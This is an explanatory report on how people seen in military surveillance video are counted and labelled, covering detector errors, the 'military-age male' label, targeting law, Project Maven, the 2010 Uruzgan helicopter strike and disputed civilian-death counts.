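# Counting and labelling groups of people in military targeting: how errors arise and how they lead to lethal decisions

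## How does a view of people on the ground become a decision to strike?

Armed forces that attack from the air often know the people below only from video. Before a strike, analysts count and describe these people for a commander, who may never see the video. Software now does part of this work. The commander uses the counts and descriptions to decide whether the law allows an attack and to estimate how many civilians it would harm. Errors in them have led to civilian deaths, including those of travellers whom US helicopters attacked in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010.

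US reports repeatedly use the label *military-age male*, or MAM, for any man or older boy whom an observer judges capable of fighting. The label describes apparent sex and age and does not indicate whether someone is a combatant. Most male farmers, drivers and schoolteachers also fit it. A *group label* is a single description that a report applies to everyone in a scene, vehicle or building.

### From picture to report

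In this invented scene, twelve people have stopped at dusk beside a pickup and a van on a dirt road: six men, a boy of fourteen, three women and two small children. One man has a rifle over his shoulder and another holds a shovel. One of the women is sitting inside the van with one of the children. A drone circles several kilometres away.

The camera loses information first. At that distance each person covers too few pixels to show a face, and if the crew switches to infrared, the picture shows heat instead of colour. The van's roof hides the woman and child inside, so only ten of the twelve people are in the picture.

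A *detector*, software that finds people and objects in an image, then draws a box around each apparent person and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold that an engineer or operator has already set. In this case, it discards the boxes around the small child, who is standing against her mother's legs, and a woman sitting in the van's shadow, but keeps one around a roll of bedding. That leaves eight people and the bedding. The display may show only the boxes and not their scores, so a figure that scored 0.51 would look the same as one that scored 0.98.

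The count is therefore nine, three below the true number. That difference understates the error, because the count omits four people and includes one object. If the detector had also boxed three bundles of firewood as people, the count would have been twelve, the correct total, but the same four people would still have been missing.

Next, an analyst or a second program categorizes each box. The six men count as MAMs. So does the boy, because "older boy" has no fixed lower age limit, and so does the mother, because her long coat hides her outline. The bedding counts as a ninth man, lying down, and the shovel as a possible weapon.

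A *screener*, the analyst who watches surveillance video and reports what it shows to the aircraft crew, summarises all this as "nine MAMs [military-aged males], armed, two vehicles". Only one man has a rifle, but the crew reads the line over the radio to a commander on the ground, who takes it to mean nine armed men. Most of the individual labels were correct and nobody lied. Yet the commander cannot learn from that line about the low-scoring boxes or the shovel, or that nobody could see into the van.

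There is little written guidance on carrying such doubt forward. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, finds limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty, and no clear doctrine for how machine error passes into finished intelligence reports. Shelby Pierson directed analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that interprets satellite and aerial imagery, and she wants much wider use of computer vision. She argues that the gap in doctrine makes agencies too cautious. Because of the same gap, a commander who receives a machine-made count may have no agreed way to judge how reliable it is.

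### Two decisions and the law that governs them

The commander must judge whether it is lawful to attack the people in view and estimate how many civilians an attack would harm. The law of armed conflict treats these as separate questions. Its fullest statement is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states.

The first question is governed by *distinction*, which requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person to be one. A civilian population also keeps its civilian character under Article 50 even if some individuals within it are not civilians,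 so if the man with the rifle is a fighter, the eleven people around him do not become targets by standing near him.

*Proportionality* governs the second. Article 51 prohibits an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule allows some civilian deaths, and compliance depends on what the attacker expected beforehand. US forces record that expectation in a *collateral damage estimate*, a forecast of how many civilians the strike will harm.

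Article 57 adds duties of *precaution*, which apply to both questions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The report "Nine MAMs, armed" affects both decisions. Suppose the man with the rifle is the only fighter present. The correct inputs would be one lawful target and eleven civilians at risk. A commander who takes all nine MAMs for fighters would instead count nine targets and no civilians, because eight civilians are counted as fighters and the other three are missing from the report. The collateral damage estimate cannot reveal the mistake about status because it is based on the same report.

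Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the common view that an attacker is "certain enough" to strike once a fixed threshold is met. They treat doubt about a target's status, doubt about civilian harm and the duty to take precautions as separate matters. States also differ on how to handle doubt. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, write in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that Britain applies the rule on doubtful targets only in cases of "substantial doubt", while under Norway's manual attackers weigh the degree of doubt against the consequences of holding fire.

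The United States never joined the Protocol, and for years its military rejected the doubt rule. The Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, denied that customary law (rules that bind states through general practice rather than a treaty) required a presumption of civilian status. It did forbid attacks on civilians based on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds. The July 2023 revision reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that the person is a military objective. The manual cautions in a footnote against reading this as a courtroom rule of evidence. The department also announced a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets, and affirmed that commanders may lawfully act at "the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they know.

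Critics inside the military found the new wording too broad. As Nasu and Watts read it, the treaty rule applies only once there is doubt, whereas the Manual presumes from the start that every target is a civilian. They worry that this will lead to hesitation in combat and accusations of unlawful killing afterwards. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*, a military lawyer objects that doubt "almost always exists" in targeting and that a legal adviser cannot say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption of civilian status. The lawyer's objection seems the stronger one where software is concerned, because neither the treaty nor the Manual names a percentage. A classifier's score of 0.85 therefore has no legal meaning until somebody decides what to do with it. US rules of engagement require *positive identification* (PID), which means reasonable certainty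 that a proposed target is a legitimate military target, but they don't define that certainty as a percentage either.

Verification also needs staff. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the Pentagon has since made deep cuts to its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response mission. They write that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the cuts may be partly reversed. Turse (2026) adds in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the department scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

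### What a camera can and cannot show

Whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on whether they belong to an armed group and on how they act. A camera can show a person's body, clothing and movements, and any object in their hand. From these an observer can infer sex and approximate age, with errors. Membership is harder to see, because fighters in non-state groups often wear no uniform and live among civilians. Governments judge it partly by what a person does for the group. Evidence of this comes from intercepted calls, informants or long observation, and a still image or a few minutes of video rarely contains it.

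Even a visible object can mislead. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock-up of a submarine's periscope display in which a classifier gives no clear answer on whether a fishing boat is military or civilian. A heat map of the image regions behind the result shows that the military score came from a harpoon. A rifle is better evidence than a harpoon, but it is far from proof in places where villagers and herdsmen carry rifles.

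*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the software was correct that there was a vehicle, but the detection gave no information about who was inside.

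### False positives, false negatives and recall

Engineers sort such errors into two kinds. A *false positive* is a report of something absent, like the roll of bedding that the detector marked as a person. A *false negative* is a failure to report something present, like the child against her mother's legs. *Recall* is the share of the people truly in a category whom the system finds or labels correctly. In the roadside scene, the detector found eight of the ten people in view, a recall of 80 percent. Twelve people were present, so its recall among everyone there was 67 percent. Tests on images usually measure recall only among people in view, because those who prepare the images cannot mark someone they cannot see.

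Lowering the detector's threshold would find more of the small children but also label more of the bedding as people. Raising it would do the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the detector's scores separate people from objects perfectly.

Labelling has its own errors. In the invented figures below, software sorts 200 people whom a detector has already found.

| True category | Labelled MAM | Labelled woman or child | Recall |
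| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 men and older boys | 114 | 6 | 95% |
| 80 women and younger children | 20 | 60 | 75% |

The software labels 174 of the 200 people correctly, or 87 percent, but that figure doesn't show how unevenly the errors fall. It mislabels a quarter of the women and children. Of the 134 people it labels MAM, 20 (about 15 percent) are women or children.

Whether an error is a false positive or a false negative depends on what the analyst is looking for. Those 20 people are false positives in a search for MAMs, but false negatives in a check for women and children, so they are left out of the collateral damage estimate. A vendor who quotes only the 95 percent recall for MAMs leaves out the number that matters most for that check, which is how many women and children were mislabelled as MAMs. Even the 114 correct MAM labels don't show how many of those men and boys are fighters.

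### What Project Maven does

The best-known system of this kind is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could watch it. According to Pierson, its core function was object detection. The name now covers both the computer-vision models that NGA runs to find and label objects in imagery and video, and Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. Military staff use Maven Smart System to see those detections alongside other intelligence.

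*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a user goes from video to strike on screen. A model marks a potential target in drone or satellite video with a yellow box. The user selects it, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result through the same interface. The system can largely automate counting the people or vehicles in an image, though analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating its labels. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users question the system in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. The steps in the invented example, from box to count to summary to decision, can therefore all happen inside one program.

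Maven is a *decision-support system*, which *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) defines as a platform that processes data to assist decision-makers. Some of these systems only recognise objects, while others combine many sources, draft briefings or rank courses of action. Wood, Robbins and colleagues insist on distinguishing these functions because a criticism of one may not apply to another. In targeting, a detector can miss a child, while a program that writes summaries can leave out a child the detector found.

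Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is scarce. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the programme has models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but gives no figures. In older tests, whose results became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The models have changed since then, and neither the tests nor NGA's claim covers the sex, age or number of people in a group. Shabibi examined the US campaign in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The number of US strikes the software aided remains classified, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of other changes in the campaigns.

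Use of Maven has still grown quickly. Officials at a conference said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A person still approves the strikes, but witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that approval alone keeps humans in control (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

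## How were the passengers of three vehicles at Uruzgan counted and labelled?

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, two SUVs and a pickup carried more than thirty civilians through Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan. The passengers were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban have persecuted. They were driving to Kandahar together and in the dark because the route crossed Taliban territory. US personnel watched them from the air for almost four hours and took them for Taliban fighters. At about 08:45 two US helicopters destroyed the vehicles, killing at least 15 people and, by some counts, 27. People watching video made every count and label, without an AI classifier.

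Much of what those people said is now public. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the military's transcript in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, after the Los Angeles Times obtained it through a freedom of information request. Army general Timothy McHale investigated the whole operation, and his file of interviews, logs and messages runs to about 2,000 pages. Air Force general Robert Otto then investigated the drone crew. The geographer Derek Gregory checks the transcript against McHale's file in his essay *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations), and Holder (2021) reads the transcript almost line by line in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*.

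### Who was watching, and who reported to whom

A 12-man US Special Forces team and some fifty Afghan police and soldiers had landed near the village of Khod at about 03:00 to look for a bomb factory. They soon intercepted radio calls urging fighters to gather and attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed vehicles driving south towards Khod. The crew could not tell from the gunship's cameras whether the passengers had weapons, so they suggested sending a Predator drone, which had a better camera.

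The Predator's crew was at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The pilot was in charge, a sensor operator aimed the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator handled written messages. The screeners, at Hurlburt Field in Florida, watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room. The coordinator read their messages aloud, and the pilot chose what to radio to the team's air controller (joint terminal attack controller) in Khod. The controller passed the information on to the ground force commander, who could not see the vehicles but had the authority to order an attack.

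A screener's observation therefore went through three people before it reached the commander. The screeners could not speak to the controller, and they did not know what the pilot was telling him.

A special operations command post at Kandahar also had the video and the chat and could have advised the commander, but its three senior officers were asleep. The captain on watch had been in the job for three weeks, and he saw no reason to wake them.

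### From "bad" vehicles to military-age males

The first label came at 04:55, before anyone had seen a weapon, when the controller told the gunship crew that the vehicles were "bad" and that "we're gonna have to work on trying to get enough to engage". He was relying on the intercepted calls, but the only link between the callers and these vehicles was that both were in the area. It later emerged that the callers spoke Pashto and the passengers Dari, as Nick Turse reported for Type Investigations (2013).

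The Predator crew began tracking the vehicles at about 05:10. Two minutes later the pilot reported "definite tactical movement" but admitted that he could not identify any weapons. At 05:29 the sensor operator remarked on cold patches on the passengers' chests in the infrared picture. The pilot explained the patches by saying that people in the area had started wrapping their weapons in their clothes so that nobody could identify them.

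Until 05:34 the crew had called the people on the screen "individuals", "passengers" or "guys". According to Geographical Imaginations, the sensor operator then read out a message from the screeners about a possible weapon on "the MAM" in the back of the pickup. The pilot repeated the term to the controller, and the crew went on using it. The screeners, who had introduced the label, argued for caution later that morning.

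### How two children became adolescents

At 05:36 the screeners wrote that there was at least one child near an SUV, then that the child was helping the MAMs to load it. When the coordinator read this out at 05:37, the sensor operator swore and asked where. He doubted that "they have kids out at this hour". The pilot said that assisting the MAM "means he's guilty". The sensor operator then conceded that it might be a teenager, so the crew had begun to describe the child as older within a minute of hearing the report.

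The pilot complained that the screener should have said "possible child", and asked why the screeners were so quick to report children and so slow to report a rifle. At 05:38 the screeners reported two children. The pilot told the controller that they were reporting a "possible rifle" in the pickup and "two possible children" in the SUV.

None of the screeners' messages about children contained the word "possible", at least as an intelligence sergeant later read them into McHale's record. But the same sergeant maintained that every such call had been "possible" before the attack, and nobody can now tell whether he read the messages word for word. The pilot told McHale that he added the word whenever the crew was unsure of a screener's call. He may have been honestly expressing the crew's doubt, but the controller had no way of knowing that the screeners didn't share it. The controller heard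 both the children and the rifle described as "possible", although the screeners had qualified only the rifle.

At 05:40 the screeners reported a man helping a child into the back of the SUV. The crew thought they saw a scuffle at the pickup and, without asking the screeners, told the controller about the "potential use of human shields".

The passengers stopped to pray at about 06:17. When the screeners reported an adolescent near one of the SUVs, the sensor operator answered that teenagers can fight. The coordinator agreed, saying, "Pick up a weapon and you're a combatant." That was wrong under the rules of engagement, which required a hostile act or hostile intent. A Marine colonel who had commanded in neighbouring Helmand told Turse that his men could not attack Afghan males merely for carrying weapons, because many off-duty Afghan soldiers and police carried them.

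At 07:38, while the vehicles were stopped for repairs, the pilot radioed that the screeners were calling "21 MAMs [military-aged males], no females and two possible children". The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about twelve, "more towards adolescents or teens", and the pilot passed this on as "early teens". By 07:39 the screeners had agreed to "adolescents", and they later reduced the number of adolescents to one. At 07:40 the controller said he would tell the commander, adding that "12-13 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous".

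Holder points out that only the description of the scene had changed in those two minutes. The controller's remark applied only to a twelve-year-old who was armed, whereas the screeners' first messages had described children standing beside a car and a man helping a child into it. The controller later told McHale that a military-age male could be "as young as 13", so a child of about twelve was too young even by his own definition.

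The reports then stopped mentioning the children. Before the attack, the pilot told the helicopter crews to expect about 21 MAMs and three rifles. The crews fired missiles and rockets, and stopped when they noticed brightly coloured clothing of the kind women wore. Six minutes after the attack began, someone watching reported women in the wreckage, and reports of children followed within 25 minutes. US troops who searched the site found no weapons.

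### How many people were there?

The report of 21 MAMs and two children was one of several counts that morning, and they differed widely.

| Time and source | Number | Description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 05:36, log at Kandahar | 43–55 | People in two groups, carrying weapons |
| After 06:02, drone crew | "upwards of 25" | "Guys" |
| About 06:20, pilot | 18 | People outside the vehicles |
| After 06:30, helicopter officer | 35–50 | Taliban with heavy weapons |
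| 07:38, pilot | 23 | 21 MAMs, two possible children, no females |
| 07:39, sensor operator | 24–25 | People |
| Before the attack, pilot | About 21 | MAMs with three rifles |
| Afterwards, US investigation | More than 30 | Civilians |

The last figure comes from U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). By that count, the 07:38 report was short by at least seven people. If all 23 people in the report were actually there, the observers found at most 77 percent of those aboard. Many passengers sat inside the vehicles for most of the morning, which probably explains much of the gap.

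The observers also mislabelled people whom the vehicles' roofs did not hide. One woman who survived said that both men and women got out at the prayer stop, so at least some women were in the open under the camera, yet the observers reported no females. Holder quotes two remarks from the transcript, about "short dudes" and about men wearing jewellery "like a girl". Whoever made them had noticed signs of women or children and still called the people men. The published record doesn't make it possible to work out how many of the unreported women were hidden and how many were among the 21 MAMs.

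Correcting only the count would not have helped, because a report of thirty MAMs and no females would have described a larger enemy force. The overcounts did make the force seem larger to the helicopter crews, who set off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban were closing in. One pilot said he thought the Special Forces team was "about to get rolled". Correcting the labels would have made far more difference, because the presence of women and small children is hard to reconcile with a Taliban attack, but it still would not have shown that none of the men was a fighter.

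Estimates of the death toll also vary, with some early ones as high as 33. Elders from the victims' villages named 23 dead, US investigators identified only 15 or 16, and the military publicly said that "up to 23" people were killed and 12 injured. Twenty-three dead and 12 injured make 35, which fits the estimate of "more than 30" people aboard. With 16 dead, the casualties come to 28, so if more than 30 people were aboard, at least a few must have escaped unhurt.

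Officials also disagreed about the sex and age of the dead. According to Stars and Stripes, the US investigation listed 23 dead men, while the Afghan cabinet counted 27 dead, including four women and a child. US officials have also used the label "military-age male" after strikes, when deciding which of the dead to record as enemies.

### What the two generals found

McHale blamed ineffective command posts, the drone crew, the ground force commander's decision to attack, and poorly defined terms. He accused the crew of a bias towards using force and of failing to pass on the screeners' assessments accurately. He found that the crew had led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed MAMs. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* quotes him calling the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". McHale judged that the strike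 fell within the rules of engagement but went against the intent of a 2009 directive on limiting civilian harm from General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

McHale also criticised the vocabulary. The crew had used "PID" to mean spotting a rifle, but the rules of engagement apply it to the whole target. He wrote that everyone involved had assumed that all adult males, and any teenager old enough to fight, were legitimate targets. He recommended that the military stop using "MAM" because it had come to imply hostility. Senior Special Forces officers objected, but McChrystal agreed with McHale and banned it. Turse still found the term in later military documents.

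Otto, who investigated only the crew, agreed with part of this. Type Investigations quotes him as writing that the crew's poor communication had obscured the adolescents' ages and let them be "transformed into military aged males". But while McHale had accepted an officer's description of a "Top Gun" mentality in the crew, Otto saw none, and he thought McHale had exaggerated the crew's part in the outcome. The Air Force's statement acknowledged mistakes and pointed out that its drone had not fired (US Air Force (2010)).

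The generals differed most clearly over the vehicles' route. By 06:40 they had turned west, away from Khod. At 07:08 the controller suggested that the vehicles might be flanking the team (circling round to attack from the side). At about 07:10 the lead screener wrote that they seemed to be "evading the area", and then that they were too far away to be flanking anyone. The pilot never passed this on. Otto defended him, saying that the pilot's job was to report position and direction, and the commander's was to interpret them.

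That defence would be stronger if the pilot had reported only position and direction all morning. But he had already reported "definite tactical movement" and possible human shields, which were both interpretations. The controller heard the crew's alarming interpretations of the video but not the screeners' reassuring one.

### Holder's explanation

Holder thinks the investigators overlooked a more basic problem, which is that the controller and the crew had decided early on that the passengers were Taliban and that a strike was desirable. In his reading, they spent the next hours trying to satisfy the rules for a strike, which in practice meant finding weapons, ruling out women and children, and describing the route as a manoeuvre. He calls this the "achievement of compliance". He does not accuse anyone of knowingly misdescribing civilians. He claims that the work gave people a reason to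 see what the rules required and no reason to ask who the passengers were.

The search for weapons is his best evidence. A crew that looks for a long time and finds no rifle should become less sure that it is watching fighters. This crew took the missing rifles as a sign that the passengers were hiding them, and under that reasoning seeing no weapons could never count in the passengers' favour. Later in the morning, when people got out unarmed, the crew supposed that they had left their weapons in the vehicles, and wondered whether they were sitting on the parts of a mortar.

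Holder also notes that McHale condemned the pilot for altering the screeners' call but did not seriously examine the controller's part. The controller had asked about toddlers and teenagers, which opened the way to treating the children as possible fighters, but McHale called the controller "the most mature voice on the radio".

### How well do these explanations hold up?

McHale's explanation implies that better reporting would have saved the passengers. The transcript only partly supports this in the case of the children. The pilot told the controller about two possible children at 05:38 and again at 07:38, and the controller promised to tell the commander. The transcript doesn't show whether he did, because it records the controller only when he spoke on the crew's radio channel. If he did, the commander attacked despite knowing that there might be children, and McHale's claim that the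 commander expected only armed MAMs is too simple.

But information did change minds at Kandahar. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer there, came to the operations centre shortly after 08:00, watched the same video and read the same messages. He reasoned that if a screener could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be quite young. He also saw no hostile act or intent, and the vehicles were almost 13 kilometres from the team, so he advised against a strike. The officers then agreed to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, but nobody told the commander in Khod before he ordered the attack.

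Cowan's advice is also a problem for Holder's argument. The lawyer worked from the rules too, but he used them to argue for restraint. The rules led people to see fighters only if they had already made up their minds, so the controller's "bad" at 04:55 seems more important than the rules.

Holder also overstates how little the crew said about civilians. He writes that the transcript contains no reference to the law of war and that the crew never visibly considered civilian harm. But according to Geographical Imaginations, the pilot asked just after 05:51 how possible children and human shields would affect the rules, and the sensor operator replied that the commander was weighing "proportionality and distinction". The sensor operator then said they might have to wait for the passengers to fire first, since that "puts any possible civilian casualties on the enemy". This remark supports Holder's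 larger point, since the crew thought about civilians mainly as an obstacle to a lawful strike.

Fear or eagerness to fire could also explain the crew's behaviour. The pilot told McHale that the "most conservative call" was the one that kept US troops safe, and he had been hearing for hours that the Taliban were about to attack them. One of the screeners thought that the crew simply wanted to fire. A frightened crew, an eager one and one intent on satisfying the rules would all have looked hard for rifles and resisted reports of children. It is therefore impossible to tell from the transcript which motive the crew had, and they probably had more than one. In their favour, the pilot often admitted that he could not tell what he was seeing, and the commander waited for hours before ordering the attack.

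The transcript also makes it easy to put too much weight on the crew. A second study, Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, explains that the transcript combines the crew's private intercom with its radio traffic. It therefore preserves nearly everything the crew said and heard. Everyone else appears only when speaking to the crew by radio, and the commander's conversations with the controller beside him are missing. The crew even seems to have been surprised when the order to attack came. The failures at Kandahar may have mattered as much as the crew's, though they are less memorable than swearing on an intercom.

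One case cannot show how often such errors happen. This one became public because civilians died and journalists and campaigners pressed for the files. No comparable transcript exists for a strike that went as planned, so nobody outside the military can check whether crews on those strikes also doubt reports of children or explain away the absence of weapons. Holder suspects that they do, partly because the investigators treated so much of the crew's conduct as ordinary. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not establish how often they do. The case also provides no evidence about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, because no machine proposed a label. The transcript does establish that a correct observation can be lost in the reporting chain before an attack. The screeners reported children more than three hours beforehand, but the helicopter crews never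 heard about them.

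## How did the label "military-age male" affect the count of civilian dead?

At Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they noticed women's clothing. If all the passengers had been men, the crews would not have had that warning, and the military might have recorded a successful attack on more than twenty fighters. After any strike, officials have to decide which of the dead to record as combatants, often without knowing who they were. According to press reports from 2012 and 2015, US officials counted dead men of military age as enemies unless someone proved otherwise. The US government denies that it classed all such men this way.

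### Origins of the category

"Military-age male" (MAM) refers to a man young enough for the draft, but the Geneva Conventions contain no such category. Shoker (2018), in *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, traces the term's use in the field back at least to Vietnam. She quotes the memoir of Colin Powell, who served there and later became secretary of state. When a helicopter crew saw a peasant who looked suspicious, "a possible MAM", the pilot would fire in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took this as hostile intent and fired at him. Powell conceded that this might be brutal, but recalled that a sniper had killed an officer he knew while the officer was watching MAMs from a helicopter. A farmer frightened by the gunfire might also move, so the test could not distinguish him from a guerrilla.

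In Iraq, US forces used the category to decide who could leave Fallujah before their assault on the city in 2004. An official said that women and children could leave, but men aged 16 to 55 had to stay in what the official called an "unbelievable combat environment".

Shoker argues that officials justified watching, detaining and sometimes attacking military-age males by marking them as a risk. She says officials never formally removed the men's civilian status, which would have been plainly illegal. She gives 16 as the lower age limit. One of her interviewees, who had worked in the drone programme, said that strikes also killed younger boys, although no official policy endorsed this. Not everyone in Afghanistan keeps track of their age, and age is nearly impossible to judge from a drone's video.

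### Two reports of a combatant default

Becker and Shane (2012), in the New York Times article *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, reported that the Obama administration's method of counting civilian deaths from drone strikes "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants". A man was counted as a civilian only if explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. The article was based on interviews with three dozen of Obama's current and former advisers, and it attributed this account of the method to "several administration officials", whom it did not name. According to a 2012 article in the archive of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, the method was thought to date from the Bush administration.

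Counterterrorism officials defended the method as simple logic. They said al-Qaeda was secretive and paranoid, so anyone found with one of its senior members was probably involved. The argument is reasonable for a man riding in a truck full of weapons, but weaker for a driver, a relative or a shopkeeper. Other officials had complained to the White House about "guilt by association". One objected that the CIA would count seven dead men and conclude that all were militants: "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

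Becker and Shane thought the method might partly explain the very low official figures for civilian deaths. A senior official had told them that the number of civilians killed by strikes in Pakistan under Obama was in the "single digits". Three former senior intelligence officials found this hard to believe. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, had said in 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" in almost a year. The counting method cannot fully explain his statement, because leaked CIA records cited by Reprieve, a legal charity, listed at least one civilian death in April 2011.

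Many later accounts rely on the Times for the counting rule. ABC News' *President Obama's Difficult, Deadly Decisions on Counter-Terrorism in Spotlight* (2012), AOAV's *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes* and the campaign paper *Sex and drone strikes* all quote the Times passage word for word, without independently confirming the rule.

Separate evidence supports the idea that military-age males were counted as combatants by default, though it comes from a different campaign. In 2015 The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* published leaked documents about Haymaker, a US special operations campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Over five months in 2012, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people, and the military labelled all of them "enemy killed in action" (EKIA). Only 19 of the dead were "jackpots", the intended targets. The intelligence source who leaked the documents said that the military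 applied the EKIA label unless evidence showed that the dead person was not a military-age male, or was one but was not an unlawful combatant.

That rule comes only from the anonymous source and isn't stated in the documents. The gap between 155 and 19 also doesn't show that the other 136 or so were civilians, since a Taliban commander's companions may also be fighters. The Intercept acknowledges that the files reveal little about whether the deaths were legitimate. But one file does show the label being applied before an identification. After a drone killed a man thought to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander, the summary recorded one enemy killed while his identity was still unconfirmed.

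### The government's answer

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published casualty totals for the first time in July 2016. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* covers 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and the end of 2015. It estimates that the strikes killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants.

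In a footnote, the government responds to the Times report without naming the newspaper. It accepts that "Males of military age may be non-combatants" and denies that it deems all such men near a target to be combatants. The government could have written this while applying the rule exactly as Becker and Shane described it, because that rule also exempted men whom later intelligence cleared.

ODNI also states in the release that its non-combatant range includes deaths where there is an "insufficient basis for assessing that the deceased is a combatant", which is harder to reconcile with the Times report. A legal critique in Common Dreams tentatively takes this to mean that people of uncertain status were counted as non-combatants. If so, the official method in 2016 was the opposite of the one the Times had described. The count would then depend on how much evidence officials considered sufficient.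 If being near a known fighter was enough, few of the dead would have been classed as uncertain.

ODNI says analysts might judge whether a man belonged to an armed group by considering, for example, whether he gave or carried out orders within it or performed functions like a soldier's. These criteria are sensible and don't depend on sex or age. But the release doesn't show how often analysts had such evidence. It gives no breakdown by strike, year or country, so nobody outside the government can compare its judgement of a particular dead man with his family's account. Common Dreams also notes that the release's list of sources omits interviews with survivors and relatives.

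Both sides may have been right about different times and places. ODNI says that its review methods "have evolved", so the rule could have changed after 2012. The release leaves out Afghanistan, so its denial does not cover the Haymaker files. The published evidence supports the claim that some US officials, in some campaigns, counted military-age males as combatants by default. It does not show that every agency did, or how many civilian deaths this hid. President Trump ended the requirement for annual figures in March 2019, according to AOAV, a British research charity.

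### Official and independent counts

Independent estimates of civilian deaths are several times higher than ODNI's. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) gives a range of 380 to 801 for the same period. The Bureau, a British news organisation, draws on press reports, leaked documents, court papers and its own field investigations. New America, a Washington think tank, relies on a smaller set of news outlets. *Rethinking the Drone War* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2016) compares both organisations' estimates with one that Pakistan's government gave a UN investigator.

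| Source | Place and years | Civilian dead | Unidentified dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODNI | Outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, 2009–2015 | 64–116 | Says it includes those it lacks a basis to call combatants |
| The Bureau | Same strikes, 2009–2015 | 380–801 | No separate class; treats unarmed people as civilians |
| New America | Pakistan, 2004–2013 | At least 258 | Lists at least 198 more as "unknown" |
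| Pakistan's government | Pakistan, 2004–2013 | At least 400 | Lists 200 more as probable non-combatants |

The last two rows cover a different period from the first two, so only figures within each pair are comparable. The treatment of unidentified people can change New America's civilian count considerably. Lewis and Vavrichek follow the legal presumption of civilian status and add New America's 198 unknowns to its 258 civilians, which raises the minimum to 456, close to the Pakistani figure. Singh's *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties* reports that in Yemen, New America counted 64 to 66 civilians and 32 to 51 unknowns among 678 to 885 dead. Counting the unknowns as civilians would raise the civilian share from 7–10 percent to 11–17 percent.

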